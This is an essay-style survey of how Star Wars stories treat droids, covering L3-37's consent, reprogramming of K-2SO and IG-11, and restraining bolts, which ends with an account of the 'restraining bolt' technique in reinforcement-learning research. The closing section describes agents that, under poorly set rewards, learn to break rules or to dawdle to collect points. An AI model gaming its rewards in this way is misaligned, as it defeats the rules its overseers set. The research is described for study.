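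SlashFilm called L3's death "fridging", a term coined by the comics writer Gail Simone for killing a female character to motivate a man's story. *Solo* also does this to Val, the gang leader's wife, who blows herself up during a robbery. Several critics found the irony of L3's fate especially cruel because servitude was what she feared most. SlashFilm's *Let's Dwell On L3-37* calls her the best thing in the film and raises the possibility that she is now "just a silent slave to the ship".

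L3 has lost her body and most of her means of speaking, and she belongs to whoever owns the ship. Nobody asked for her consent, though nobody could have while she was offline. Her last moments don't show what she would have wanted. The closest anyone comes to discussing her fate with her is when she asks Lando, "What's happening to me?" Waller-Bridge, who recalls the line in CinemaBlend's *How Solo: A Star Wars Story's L3-37 Differs From Other Star Wars Droids*, took it as a sign of self-awareness.

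Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency on the assumption that she would want to live. Lando could assume the same of L3, and add that she would have wanted to save him. This is a reasonable defence of plugging her into the ship, but it applies only during the emergency. Afterwards, Lando has plenty of time, and he knows better than anyone what L3 thought of organic overlords. He could look for another body for her or find a droid to talk to her. Instead he bets the ship at cards and loses it to Han. Howard seems to have felt that L3's story was unfinished. According to Travis, he said "one would hope" that Lando could rebuild her someday, perhaps leaving the *Falcon* a bit of her intelligence. Zutter also hoped that a sequel would put L3 in a new body, but no sequel followed.

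All this assumes that L3 survives in the Falcon. *Star Wars Twitter Account Confirms Major Retcon to the Millennium Falcon* (2018) reports a milder view, on which she was more like an organ donor. The article attributes this view to people who deny that L3 was self-aware and see only mechanical parts. But human donors have minds, so someone could also hold this view while believing that L3 had a mind and that it ended in Lando's arms. The question of consent is then less disturbing, but it still matters, because we usually care whether a donor agreed. The filmmakers plainly wanted more of L3 to survive than this, and the official Twitter account inserted "L3" into the ship's name.

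Punch Drunk Critics' *'Solo' And The Ridiculous Outrage Over L3-37* accepts that L3 survives in the ship and welcomes this. It argues that she keeps her brassy temperament and chooses whom to help. The ship keeps embarrassing Han because she dislikes how he looks after it, and flies well for Lando because she prefers him. Since she goes on to save the heroes many times, the article considers her "the heart and soul of the Rebellion" rather than a helpless victim.

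This is an appealing way to rewatch the old films, but it relies on the same breakdowns that Birth.Movies.Death. used as evidence of L3's misery. Slaves refuse to work when they have no other way to object, so refusing doesn't show that she is free to leave. Neither does being useful to the Rebellion, since R2-D2 also saves the heroes many times and still has owners.

### What the writers intended

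*Solo*'s writers were thinking about the *Falcon*. When an interviewer asked them about C-3PO's remark on the ship's dialect, Jonathan Kasdan said they had talked a lot about how to "retcon a little bit", that is, to change what earlier stories mean by adding to their past. They wanted L3 to be a great character and also "a part of the story we didn't realize was there", he said in the answer, which is quoted in SlashFilm's *How L3-37 Makes Us Reinterpret A Classic 'Star Wars' Moment*. He thought that giving the *Falcon* her personality enriched the older films.

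Pop Culture Detective claims that the writers did this only as a callback to C-3PO's line. That is unfair to Kasdan, whose answer is about giving the ship a character. Punch Drunk Critics errs the other way in suggesting that Lawrence Kasdan, who co-wrote *The Empire Strikes Back*, may have been planning for L3 all along. His son's use of the word "retcon" makes that very unlikely.

Kasdan's answer helps explain why the upload upset people. He thought of L3 as an addition to the *Falcon*, so for him she gained a place in three beloved films. Viewers who had spent an hour with her asked what being part of the ship would be like for her. Kasdan doesn't mention her wishes in that interview, or in the 52 notes on the film that he published in September 2018.

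### The novelization: a choice during a reboot

Mur Lafferty, who wrote the *Solo* novelization, did consider L3's wishes. The book came out in September 2018, after Lucasfilm released an excerpt in August. Lafferty told StarWars.com that L3 was her favourite character to expand, and that she wanted L3's "death or transformation -- whatever you want to call it" to be meaningful (Baver, 2018, *Scoundrels, Saw Gerrera, and the Sith*). She wrote most of the book from the script before she saw the film, so the scene may not have been a reply to critics.

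In the excerpt, L3 becomes conscious while the ship's computer is restarting, and the *Falcon* tells her that she can die as the liberator of Kessel's droids or join with the ship and save everyone on board. L3 finds the idea ridiculous and doesn't want to "be a slave inside a ship forever". The *Falcon* insists that being a ship isn't so bad, but L3 objects that a ship goes exactly where its pilot tells it. The *Falcon* says that she did the same as a co-pilot. When she answers that she could have left anytime, it replies, "But you never did."

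The *Falcon* then tells L3 that if she refuses, she, Lando and the others will die. L3 notices that its voice is growing clearer because the restart is almost done. "You tricked me," she says. The *Falcon* answers that they could not have joined without her consent, and that she made her decision a while ago but couldn't admit it. The joined mind says it is something new, more than either the ship or L3.

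Readers disagreed sharply about this. On the fan site TheForce.Net, Steve's *Does L3-37 Dream Of Electric Sheep?* (2018) called it "brilliant and very compelling". Gardner, in The Mary Sue's *The Way the Solo Novel Treats Female Droid L3-37 Is Horrifying*, thought it confirmed viewers' worst fears. She argued that L3's consent is worthless because the *Falcon* threatens her with oblivion and her closest friend with death. She also said it was gaslighting to claim that L3 had already decided. ComicBook.com reported that L3 accepts reluctantly, and doubted that this would satisfy everyone.

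Gardner is not quite right about the threat, which comes from the Imperial fighters and the storm and would destroy the *Falcon* along with everyone else. A surgeon who tells a patient she will die without an amputation gives her a terrible choice but doesn't coerce her. Lafferty also gives L3 some power to refuse, since the restart seems to stall when she says no.

The deception is a more serious problem. L3 believes that they are still discussing whether to join when the process is nearly complete. The *Falcon* then explains that she had agreed without knowing it. People do sometimes make up their minds before they admit it, but the *Falcon* wants her agreement, which makes it a poor judge of whether she has given it. If an unspoken decision is enough, L3's spoken refusal has no effect.

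If L3 does agree, she also does so under a few minutes of pressure, to an arrangement that lasts for decades. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all future freedom. L3 makes nearly the same point when she tells the *Falcon* that a co-pilot can leave. In Lafferty's version, neither the *Falcon* nor anybody on board offers her a way out once they are safe.

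Lafferty was more successful with the conversation between L3 and Qi'ra. In the book, L3 asks Qi'ra before the job on Kessel, "Where's your restraining bolt?" Lafferty explained to Baver that Qi'ra has moved from master to master, and that L3 gives her a little sense of agency. In the film, L3 amuses Qi'ra in the cockpit by talking about her love life. Lafferty takes L3's politics seriously by having her notice that Qi'ra isn't free either, and makes Qi'ra the one who has something to learn.

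### "Faith in an Old Friend"

Two years later, Brittany N. Williams wrote about L3's life inside the ship. Her story "Faith in an Old Friend" appears in *From a Certain Point of View: The Empire Strikes Back* (2020), an anthology that retells the film through its minor characters. It takes place while the *Falcon* hides on an asteroid and Han and Leia fall in love. According to We Got This Covered's *New Star Wars Book Reveals More About Lando's Pansexual Relationship With L3-37*, L3 shares the computer with V5-T, the transport droid the factory installed, and ED-4, a hacker built for corporate espionage. The three call themselves the Millennium Collective, and L3 encourages the other two to keep their own names and personalities.

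On the ship's camera, L3 watches Han and Leia embrace and remembers how Lando's heart rate used to change when she was near. She feels "something like sadness", and ED-4 gives her a friendly nudge. Williams writes that L3 no longer has the body she spent so long building or the partner she loved, "but she wasn't alone, and for that she was thankful". Epicstream quotes another line that says L3 would have shrugged if she still could. Dork Side of the Force (2020) welcomes "the complete story" behind C-3PO's complaint about the ship's dialect, which is that he has three droids to deal with when he plugs in.

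In the story, L3 still has a personality, a sense of humour and friends, and she can talk to any droid that connects with the ship, which answers some of the objections to the upload. We Got This Covered reports that fans raised this last point when a Reddit user called her fate "a hellish nightmare" that made her a silent slave for eternity. They replied that R2-D2 gets on so well with the *Falcon*'s computers that they swap dirty jokes, which annoys C-3PO. Williams also makes L3 an organiser again, on a small scale. She can't free the other two, but she can persuade them to remain individuals, whereas Lafferty describes a joined mind that is no longer just L3.

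L3 still can't leave, though, or talk to the organics who fly her. Her gratitude is believable in someone who has lost nearly everything and made friends among her fellow captives. It makes her captivity bearable, but Williams doesn't hide what she has lost. The story also creates a new problem about consent, since the Collective can watch and listen to everyone on board, including Han and Leia, who don't know about it.

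### Whether a later book can repair a film

Under Lucasfilm's canon policy, Lafferty and Williams can add to what happened in *Solo*. Authors often repair plots this way. In 2016, *Rogue One* explained the Death Star's convenient weakness in the 1977 film by revealing that its designer had put it there on purpose, and the older film is no worse for it. If the only complaint about L3 were that nobody knew whether she was conscious or unhappy inside the *Falcon*, the books would settle it.

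Even if L3 gives valid consent in Lafferty's scene, it does little to excuse how the others behave. Lando sees lights flicker, but he, Han and Qi'ra know nothing of the conversation. If they were wrong to wire her into the ship without considering her wishes, her secret agreement makes them lucky but no more considerate. If the emergency justified what they did, that justification doesn't depend on the book's scene. Either way, Lando later gambles away a ship that he believes contains her.

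A book also can't change how a film directs its audience's sympathy. *Solo* moves from Lando's grief to Han's excitement at flying the *Falcon*, and viewers feel that shift whether or not a novelist has supplied what the film left out. Far more people saw the film than will read the anthology. Those who know both may notice the omission more, because Lafferty shows that a few lines of dialogue would have been enough to give L3 an opinion.

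A later book can change how people read an earlier work by making its omissions obvious. Jean Rhys's *Wide Sargasso Sea* (1966) gave a childhood and a voice to the mad wife whom Mr Rochester keeps locked in an attic in Charlotte Brontë's *Jane Eyre*. Many readers have since pitied her and distrusted Rochester, but nobody credits Brontë with Rhys's sympathy. Rhys was free to accuse Rochester, whereas Lafferty and Williams were writing for the company that made *Solo* and had to leave L3 where the film left her. They could explain her captivity and give her companions, but they couldn't free her.

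*Solo* also had to fit the older films, in which nobody knows L3-37 is in the *Millennium Falcon* except Luke's droids, who can talk to the ship. In *The Empire Strikes Back*, C-3PO talks to it at Han's request. He complains about its dialect, and the only message he passes on is that a power coupling needs replacing.

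## Droids in series, comics and games since 2019

L3-37 was offline when the crew plugged her into the *Falcon*, so nobody could ask for her consent. In the next film, *The Rise of Skywalker* (2019), C-3PO's friends do ask for his consent. They need to read a dagger's inscription, written in the language of the Sith, the Jedi's ancient enemies. C-3PO understands it at once, but his programming forbids him to translate it, under a rule he believes the senate of the old Republic passed. A droidsmith named Babu Frik can force the translation out of him, but the process will erase his memory.

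C-3PO protests, then gives in when he considers that if the mission fails, everything they have done will have been for nothing. On the workbench, he tells the pilot Poe Dameron that he is taking "one last look, sir, at my friends". Bail Organa gave him no say in *Revenge of the Sith*, but here the director, J. J. Abrams, lets him make the decision and tries to move the audience to tears with his farewell.

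Abrams puts jokes on either side of the farewell. Poe complains that the one time they need C-3PO to talk, he can't. When C-3PO wakes up, he politely introduces himself to his old friends. He had refused to rely on R2-D2's backup because he thought R2-D2's memory was unreliable, but the backup works and he is soon as fussy as ever. Nobody objects to the rule that lets a long-dead government decide what C-3PO may say. The film's clearest remark about the mistreatment of droids concerns D-O, a small droid who shrinks from the hand of Rey, the heroine. She guesses that somebody treated him badly and tells him he is with them now.

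### IG-11, assassin and nurse

The hero of *The Mandalorian*, which began a month before that film came out, hates droids. Din Djarin is a bounty hunter whose parents died when battle droids attacked his home. In the first episode he works briefly with IG-11, an assassin droid of the same type as IG-88, then shoots him to stop him from killing a small alien child, later named Grogu. A farmer named Kuiil takes the wrecked droid home, repairs him and reprograms him as a nurse and protector.

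Kuiil tells Din that droids are neither good nor bad, only "neutral reflections of those who imprint them". If so, reprogramming IG-11 took nothing from him, since he had no character of his own to lose. But Kuiil also describes patiently teaching him everything again, with affirmation, and says that a personality developed as his experience grew, which sounds more like raising a child than adjusting a tool. Kuiil is a former indentured servant who worked for years to buy his freedom, yet he never compares his own history with the droid's.

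At the end of the season, IG-11 blows himself up so that the others can escape. He tells Din not to be sad, because he has never been alive, then observes from Din's voice that Din is sad anyway. The first episode sets this up with a joke in which IG-11 keeps trying to self-destruct, as his manufacturer requires, and Din keeps talking him out of it. Gizmodo's *The Mandalorian’s Relationship With Droids Is Completely Messed Up* treats the sacrifice as the climax of Din's recovery from his childhood trauma. The scene works well in that role, but it makes the droid's death matter mostly for what it teaches a human.

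The third season, in 2023, undoes some of the lesson. Din tries to revive IG-11 because he wants a droid he can trust on an expedition, but the half-repaired machine drags itself across the floor, trying to kill Grogu. Apparently the friend Din mourned existed only in the programming Kuiil had added. Mechanics then turn the empty body into a vehicle for Grogu, who drives it around pressing buttons that make it say "yes" and "no". This is very funny, and none of the characters finds it an odd way to treat a friend's remains. By the end of the season IG-11 has a new memory circuit and a job as the town's marshal, but we never see anyone ask him whether he wants it.

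Din makes do with R5-D4, the red astromech whose head blew open in front of Luke's uncle in the 1977 film. Gizmodo complains that Din now believes one droid is good but constantly berates R5-D4.

### "Guns for Hire" and the droids who want to work

In "Guns for Hire", an episode from April 2023, Din and his fellow Mandalorian Bo-Katan Kryze visit Plazir-15, a planet of domed cities where droids do the work. Many are old Imperial or Separatist machines that have been reprogrammed. Some have begun attacking people, and the planet's rulers, a duchess and her husband Captain Bombardier, ask the visitors to deal with them.

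Bo-Katan suggests switching the droids off. According to Archivum's *Chapter 22*, the security chief, Commissioner Helgait, explains that a cut-off switch exists but the citizens have voted against any interruption in service. No character mentions the droids having a vote. The citizens spend their time on recreation, the arts and direct democracy, and Helgait says they could no longer survive without the droids.

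At the docks, Din walks along a line of battle droids loading cargo and kicks them to see which will react. Their foreman, in the squeaky voice of the prequels' battle droids, warns him not to. Most of the loaders ignore Din, but one pushes him aside and runs, and he and Bo-Katan chase it through the streets and shoot it. The director, Bryce Dallas Howard, plays the kicking as comedy. According to Gizmodo, Din wanted revenge and "bullied his way to getting it". Bo-Katan tells him to let her do the talking next time, but she is objecting to his detective work, not to his treatment of the loaders. The droid that ran turns out to be one of the faulty ones, which also excuses Din.

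A token on the wreck leads them to a bar called the Resistor. Its customers are all droids, whereas a bartender in the 1977 film refused to serve them. The room falls silent when the two humans come in. Din threatens to pull out the bartender's memory circuit. The bartender says his customers want to help because they fear the attacks will lead humans to replace them. The New Republic, which governs much of the galaxy after the Empire's fall, would scrap most of these droids, but Plazir has given them a second chance. The bartender adds that human life is so short, and that the droids' creators don't ask much of them. The other droids beep in agreement.

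Inverse's *The Mandalorian Just Expanded on the Most Mysterious Culture in Star Wars* finds this touching and argues that if droids deserve rights, they also have the right "to just work and be happy". That is a reasonable answer to anyone who assumes that every droid secretly agrees with L3-37. But a right to work normally comes with a right to stop, and the bartender mentions only work and the scrapyard. The man he is talking to has also just threatened to take out his memory. The bartender may be sincere, but he would have good reason to say the same thing if he weren't.

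The bartender's drinks make his testimony even harder to judge. He serves everyone Nepenthé, a lubricant containing tiny particles that patch the droids' programming whenever the city's central computer changes its commands. /Film's *The Mandalorian Goes All Blade Runner On Droid Labor* traces the name to the *Odyssey*, where nepenthe is a drug that makes people forget grief, and raises the question of whether the droids are drinking away their sorrows or becoming more docile. In Homer, Helen slips the drug into her guests' wine without telling them. The bartender knows what he is pouring, so the droids may know too, but because the drink changes their programming, they can't easily tell whether they like their jobs.

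The defence that some robots are built to want service doesn't fit Plazir well either, because its droids were built to fight and only later repurposed. Humans who served the wrong side are treated more gently there. Bombardier, a former Imperial officer, went through an amnesty programme that left his mind intact, then married the Duchess and now rules beside her.

The culprit is Helgait, who is still loyal to the Separatists and slipped microscopic droids into a batch of Nepenthé. When the heroes corner him, he threatens to turn the whole droid workforce on the population. The Duchess exiles him and says she may one day forgive him. In Archivum's detailed summary, nobody accuses him of wronging the droids, although he took over their minds and the heroes destroyed at least two of them as a result.

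Several reviewers thought Jon Favreau, who wrote the episode, had raised a good question and dropped it. GamesRadar+ found the politics of droid labour "only ever prodded at gently", and Space.com's *The Mandalorian season 3 episode 6 review* complained that life on Plazir goes on with "no one having learned anything new". Gizmodo called it one of the most morally repugnant hours the franchise has produced, while doubting that anyone intended the cruelty. The verdict is severe for an episode that is mostly a detective spoof with celebrity guests, but Favreau had a droid defend the servitude that Lucas had left in the background, then let the heroes restore it and receive the planet's highest honour.

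### Mourning with B2EMO

Tony Gilroy's *Andor* follows Cassian Andor, a thief who becomes a rebel spy, in the five years before *Rogue One*. His adoptive mother, Maarva, lives on the industrial planet Ferrix with B2EMO, or Bee, a boxy old salvage droid who stammers and needs frequent recharging. Near the end of the first season (2022), Maarva dies while Cassian is away.

Gilroy opens the next episode low to the ground with Bee as neighbours clear out the house. Brasso, a family friend, wants to take him home, but Bee refuses because he wants Maarva and doesn't want to be alone. Brasso, a large, tired man, agrees to stay the night and sits down with him. The scene has no joke to relieve Bee's misery, whereas C-3PO's fears usually come with a laugh.

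In Inverse's *Star Wars canon is fixing the most bigoted thing about the classic*, Ryan Britt treats this scene as evidence of a wider change. He points out that no one suggests switching Bee off or erasing his memory. The owners in the tie-in fiction would probably have wiped him, since being too sad to leave the house is the kind of quirk they complain about. Britt concludes that Bee is "a citizen of Ferrix" rather than a pet or a tool.

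Bee then helps start an uprising. At Maarva's funeral he projects a hologram she recorded, in which she tells the town that it has been asleep and must fight the Empire. An Imperial officer knocks him over to stop the recording, and the crowd attacks the soldiers. Lioi (2026), in *Friends Everywhere*, argues that Bee succeeds because the Imperials don't notice him until it is too late, and that the people then "erupt on his behalf". The first point is a good one, and it recalls the Imperial officer who let the escape pod go in the 1977 film. The second is less certain, because the townspeople have other reasons to be angry. Maarva has just called on them to fight, and the officer has interrupted her message at her own funeral.

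Lioi also suggests that the hologram looks like a Jedi's ghost, and that Gilroy may be hinting that the Force flows through droids. But the hologram looks at least as much like the Princess Leia message that R2-D2 carried, which was only a recording.

Gilroy never says who owns Bee after Maarva's death. It doesn't seem to matter on Ferrix, because his neighbours treat him as one of the bereaved. In the closing minutes of the series, which ended in 2025, he is playing with another droid on a farming planet.

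### The droid the heroes rewrote

K-2SO first appeared in *Rogue One* (2016) as a tall Imperial security droid whom Cassian has reprogrammed for the Rebellion. He is rude, gloomy and very funny. Cassian explains that K-2SO says whatever comes into his circuits as a by-product of the reprogramming, so the rebels either gave him his comic personality or let it out.

In one scene, Jyn Erso, the heroine, shoots a security droid identical to K-2SO, who then steps up behind it and asks whether she knew it wasn't him. She says of course she did, a little too quickly. The joke is on Jyn, but the dead droid differed from her friend only in its programming and experience. K-2SO dies later while holding off stormtroopers so that she and Cassian can steal the Death Star plans, and the director, Gareth Edwards, treats his death as seriously as any other. Fandom's *K-2SO and the Illusion of Droid Choice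 in ‘Rogue One’* asks whether such a droid ever really chooses, or can only act within the limits of its programming. It adds that if K-2SO has any self-awareness, treating him as property is "akin to slavery".

A 2017 Marvel comic showed how K-2SO joined the Rebellion, and in this version he is clearly reprogrammed against his will. TheWrap's *K-2SO Returns* describes Cassian and two other rebels trying several times to reprogram him. Each time he wakes up still wanting to detain or kill Cassian, so they hit his kill switch and try again.

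The second season of *Andor* replaced that story in 2025. The Empire sends security droids into a crowd of protesters on the planet Ghorman to help massacre them. Den of Geek's *K-2SO’s Origin in Andor Season 2 Is Even Darker Than We Thought* confirms that the future K-2SO took part. Cassian brings back the damaged droid, and Lucasfilm's *"Welcome to the Rebellion" Episode Guide* says "the rebels reprogram a salvaged KX droid", using a word one would use for a ship. No one in the series speaks up for whatever mind the droid had before it was reprogrammed.

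The rebels had good practical reasons for what they did. They were at war, the droid would have gone on killing, and the only obvious alternative was to leave it in pieces. It had not chosen its loyalty to the Empire any more than it chose its later loyalty to Cassian. But rebels don't give captured human soldiers new loyalties, and if someone invented a way to do it, viewers would expect *Andor*, of all *Star Wars* series, to comment on it. Its writers understand forced labour very well when the labourers are human. Much of the first season takes place in an Imperial prison where men assemble machine parts in shifts, on a floor that can electrocute them, and eventually learn that no one is ever released.

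It is unclear how much of K-2SO's devotion comes from the procedure. Alan Tudyk, who plays him, says in *Andor’s Alan Tudyk Captures the Childlike Joy of K-2SO* (Fabello, 2025) that he imagined a learning period afterwards, with "a lot of slow trust" to build. He thinks of K-2SO as a child and Cassian as more or less his father. This makes the partnership sound like something the two worked out themselves. The learning period also resembles what Kuiil did with IG-11, and in both stories the affection that follows makes it easy to forget how the relationship began.

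Tudyk also changed K-2SO's last confrontation with an Imperial officer. In the script, K-2SO recited his old Imperial designation as he crossed a bridge towards the man. Tudyk preferred to have him hit the officer and say only "No", a satisfying refusal addressed to the droid's former owners.

### Scourge and Ajax Sigma

Charles Soule uses droid servitude for horror in *Dark Droids*, a five-issue Marvel comic from 2023 that crosses over with several other series. The Scourge, an ancient consciousness, wakes and spreads from droid to droid like an infection. Because droids work everywhere, it soon has agents among both the rebels and the Imperials. In the ComicsXF review *Dark Droids #1 Headlines Our First War Reports*, Austin Gorton calls droids "essentially, a slave race" and says that most *Star Wars* stories avoid the problem by not drawing attention to it, whereas Soule builds his plot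 on it.

Looper objects that the Scourge draws attention to the droids' subservience but discredits the cause by being such a maniacal villain. The objection would fit IG-88 or HK-01 better. The Scourge swallows the minds of other droids and uses their bodies, so he is more like the worst possible owner than a liberator. Soule gives the case for freedom to the Scourge's opponent, Ajax Sigma. According to Wookieepedia's *Ajax Sigma*, Ajax fought for droid freedom centuries earlier, until the Jedi struck him down. His neural core survived, and droids later rebuilt him on Mechis III, the planet whose factories IG-88 seized in Legends. He now leads them as a kind of priest.

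Ajax is a former insurgent, but Soule makes him a protector of droids who think for themselves, and he goes to war because the Scourge is destroying their minds. The franchise has few droids who demand freedom and have a following without being treated as a joke or killing for fun. What Ajax can achieve is limited because the comic takes place just before *Return of the Jedi*, which never mentions him. Bleeding Cool's *Star Wars Dark Droids Sets Up A New Future For Ajax Sigma* reports that the last issue leaves him looking for somewhere else to pursue his mission.

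### ND-5 and the bolt

The video game *Star Wars Outlaws* (2024) shows better than any of the films what a restraining bolt does to the droid who wears it. The player controls Kay Vess, a young thief whom the criminal Jaylen Vrax hires for a robbery. Vrax sends ND-5, a commando droid left over from the Clone Wars, to help her and watch her. The two become friends over the course of the game. But when Kay refuses to go along with Vrax's plans, he activates ND-5's bolt and the droid knocks her out, as GameRiv's *Star Wars Outlaws* describes.

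By then the player has spent hours with ND-5, and sees the restraining bolt turn him against someone he cares about. Kay later removes it. According to Sportskeeda, he is then free to go anywhere and chooses to leave with her. Unlike Luke with R2-D2, Kay takes the bolt off for the droid's sake, and nobody makes a joke of it.

Players can keep exploring after the story ends, but the developers forgot to remove the bolt from the freed ND-5's chest, so he was still wearing it as he accompanied them. Fans asked for its removal. Asked about this in Game File's *A brief Star Wars Outlaws Endgame Q&A*, the creative director, Julian Gerighty, said he hadn't raised it with his team, "but it has to happen".

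In February 2026, Mike Chen's *Star Wars Outlaws: Low Red Moon* filled in the droid's past. ND-5 arrives to assassinate Vrax's wealthy family, and Vrax, who survives, resets him to serve and protect the man he came to kill. At an earlier meeting, when Vrax asked if he could shorten the droid's designation to "Endee-Five", the droid replied, "I have no preference." Chen narrates half the book from ND-5's point of view. Mynock Manor's *Canon Novel Review* admires how his detached, calculating language loosens as he learns to act on hunches and take account of what people believe. He also acquires a preference about the bolt. The Cosmic Circus' *Star Wars Outlaws* describes his frustration as Vrax keeps promising to free him from it and never does. (It also credits Chen with the first droid's point of view in a *Star Wars* book, but IG-88 had one in 1996.)

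The publisher, Penguin Random House, describes ND-5 as programmed to be loyal and says Vrax has earned this loyalty by treating him as "more than just a weapon". Vrax can hardly have earned loyalty that he installed, and he seems to know this, since he never trusts it enough to take off the bolt.

### Correction or exceptions

These works don't treat droids alike, even within a single series:

| Droids | Means of control | Who objects for the droid's sake? | Played as a joke? |
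|---|---|---|---|
| C-3PO, *The Rise of Skywalker* | A memory wipe he accepts | C-3PO, at first | Yes, except for his farewell |
| IG-11, *The Mandalorian* | Reprogramming | Nobody | Partly |
| The workers in "Guns for Hire" | Reprogramming, kept up to date by their drinks | Nobody | Mostly |
| B2EMO, *Andor* | None on screen | Perhaps the crowd on Ferrix | No |
| K-2SO, *Andor* | Reprogramming | Nobody | The procedure isn't, but his manner is |
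| Many droids, *Dark Droids* | Ownership, then possession by the Scourge | Ajax Sigma | No |
| ND-5, *Star Wars Outlaws* | Reprogramming and a restraining bolt | Kay | No |

Britt's case for a correction is strongest on tone. Since 2019, writers have repeatedly asked audiences to take a droid's grief, fear or captivity seriously, without a joke to soften it, and have let human characters notice how droids are treated. In the series *Obi-Wan Kenobi* (2022), as /Film recalls, ten-year-old Leia scolds her cousin for being rude to a droid. Leia is being raised by Bail Organa, who ordered C-3PO's memory wipe the year she was born.

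Some of Britt's other evidence is weaker. As an example of how badly droids used to be treated, he says that Luke put restraining bolts on R2-D2 and C-3PO, but the Jawas did that, and Luke took R2-D2's off. He also suggests that people on Ferrix may have heard about L3-37's revolt on Kessel five years earlier and reconsidered their view of droids. Nobody in *Andor* mentions her, though, and Maarva's household could simply be fond of Bee, as Luke was of R2-D2. Britt wrote in 2022, before "Guns for Hire" and before *Andor* showed the rebels reprogramming K-2SO.

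Looper, writing in 2026, accepts that characters such as B2EMO receive love and respect, but points out that the people who love them "are still their owners". It compares Din's gradual acceptance of droids to the film *Green Book*, in which a white driver overcomes his prejudice by befriending a black musician. Din's change of heart is also about Din, and it does nothing for the droids on the docks of Plazir. Looper's view fits the evidence better than Britt's. Writers are much more willing than before to grant that a particular droid is someone, but hardly more willing to have a character conclude that nobody should own droids. *Outlaws* comes closest, because it makes the restraining bolt hateful, but Kay frees one friend and goes back to her career as a thief.

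Lioi, who once wrote about R2-D2 as his boyhood hero, calls droids the most prominent slave "race" of the franchise. He argues that a droid rebellion runs alongside the human one and that critics often overlook it. He counts R2-D2, C-3PO, L3-37, Chopper, Bee and K-2SO among the rebels. He is right that the Rebellion would have failed many times without droids, and that organic characters take this for granted. He also reads the droids as an allegory of the fans, who talk back even though Disney expects them to consume what it gives them.

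But most of the droids on Lioi's list fight for the freedom of organics. R2-D2 risks his life for Leia's cause and never asks for anything for astromechs. L3-37 does fight for droids, and Lioi says she "sacrificed her original form" to become the *Falcon*, but in the film guards shoot her, and her friends then wire what is left of her into the ship. Lioi counts forced reprogramming among the signs that droids are slaves, yet he introduces K-2SO as Cassian's "sardonic partner" and doesn't discuss how the rebels acquired him. A droid rebellion needs a leader like Ajax Sigma, and few people outside the comics' readership have heard of him.

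A Looper article proposes a Senate motion for droid rights. The cause has a campaigner with ties to a senator in Alexander Freed's novel *The Mask of Fear* (2025), set soon after the Empire's founding. The senator, Mon Mothma, later one of the heroes of *Andor*, is seeking votes to limit the Emperor's power. According to Polhemus (2026), in *Book Review*, she makes deals with politicians she despises and breaks promises to her friends and allies, including the campaigner. Polhemus counts this among the parts of her humanity that she gives up for the greater cause.

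## "Restraining bolt" and "clanker" applied to real machines

Computer scientists have borrowed the *Star Wars* term "restraining bolt" for one way of making a learning program follow rules. Since 2025, people who resent robots and chatbots have called them "clankers", the clone soldiers' name for battle droids in *The Clone Wars*.

### A restraining bolt for software

The technical term "restraining bolt" comes from four computer scientists at Sapienza University in Rome. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) quotes Lucasfilm's definition from *Restraining Bolt* and adds the word "agent's" in brackets after "droid's". An agent, in their field, is a program that learns by trying actions and receiving points for some of them. It gradually settles on a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation to collect as many points as it can.

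One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It knows where the food and the people are, and it earns points for each delivery. It can't tell one guest from another or remember who has had what, so it learns only to bring something to somebody by the shortest route. The host wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. The host could rebuild the robot so that it recognises people and keeps records. De Giacomo and colleagues attach a separate module instead, the bolt, which has its own sensors for each guest's identity, age and items received. (They suggest that a commercial face-recognition service could supply the first two.)

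The host writes the rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. "No alcohol for minors" becomes "always, if the guest is a minor, the drink is not alcoholic". Software then converts each rule into a small state machine, which is a set of stages and the events that lead from one to another. For the rule about one drink and one snack, a guest could be at one of five stages: nothing yet, drink only, snack only, both, or rule broken.

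While the robot practises in a simulator, the bolt tracks events and updates the state machine. It sends the robot the current stage and, when a rule is met, extra points, but not the ages or names behind them. The robot learns as before, except that it now chooses its actions based on the stage as well as its surroundings. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, this is enough for the robot to learn the best policy, and that nobody has to work out how its representation of the world relates to the bolt's.

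Suppose a robot has time for two deliveries to one guest. Each delivery earns 10 points, minus 1 for fetching a drink from the bar or 4 for fetching a snack from the distant kitchen. The bolt adds a bonus if the guest ends up with one of each.

| The two deliveries | Points without a bolt | With a bonus of 8 | With a bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drinks | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| A drink and a snack | 15 | 23 | 17 |
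| Two snacks | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Without a bolt, the robot learns to bring two drinks. A bonus of 8 makes the drink and the snack the better choice, but with a bonus of 2 the robot still brings two drinks and breaks the rule every time. The robot also needs the message "drink only" to know which stage it has reached. When it returns to the bar after the first delivery, everything looks as it did before, so without a memory it would have no reason to do anything different.

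In the simulated party, which had two guests, the robot took about a minute to find a policy that obeyed the rules. De Giacomo and colleagues also tried the method on Breakout, an arcade game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Their rule was to clear the columns from left to right. The same bolt worked on a program that could only move its paddle and on one that could also shoot, although the two learned different ways of complying. Similarly, a farmer in the film can fix a restraining bolt to any droid without knowing how the droid works inside.

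The method does not guarantee obedience, though. The agent may break rules while it is learning, and may still break them afterwards if the host demands something the agent cannot do.

### Why the bolt began to punish

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), at the Vienna University of Technology, adapted the method to social, legal and ethical norms in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. They found that rewarding an agent for obeying can backfire, because most norms apply only in certain circumstances. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account by two of the researchers, gives the example of a car that must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. In logic, such a rule also counts as satisfied when there are no pedestrians. A car rewarded whenever the rule is satisfied is therefore rewarded on an empty road, and may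 learn to dawdle there.

Neufeld and colleagues worked through a case of this with a simulated merchant who gathers ore and wood, sells them at a market and sometimes runs into bandits. The merchant earns 50 points for gathering an item and 100 for selling it. A bolt forbids cutting wood and gives a bonus at every step unless the merchant has just broken the ban. Points lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay, a common setting.

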